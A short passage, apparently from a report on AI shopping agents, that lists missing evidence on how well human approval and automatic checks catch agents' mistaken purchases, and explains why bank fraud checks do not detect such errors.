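Several results from code therefore have no apparent counterpart in live commerce:

- the share of wrong purchases that people catch when they approve real orders with their own money
- the miss and false alarm rates of an automatic check on agents' real payments
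- a comparison of lasting losses with and without approval
- how often, how quickly and at what cost people manage to reverse an agent's wrong order, refund or price change

Banks have long measured how well they detect fraud, but those figures don't show how well checks catch an agent's mistaken purchases. A fraud check looks for signs that someone other than the cardholder is paying. When an agent orders the wrong laptop, the card, the address and the customer are all genuine.
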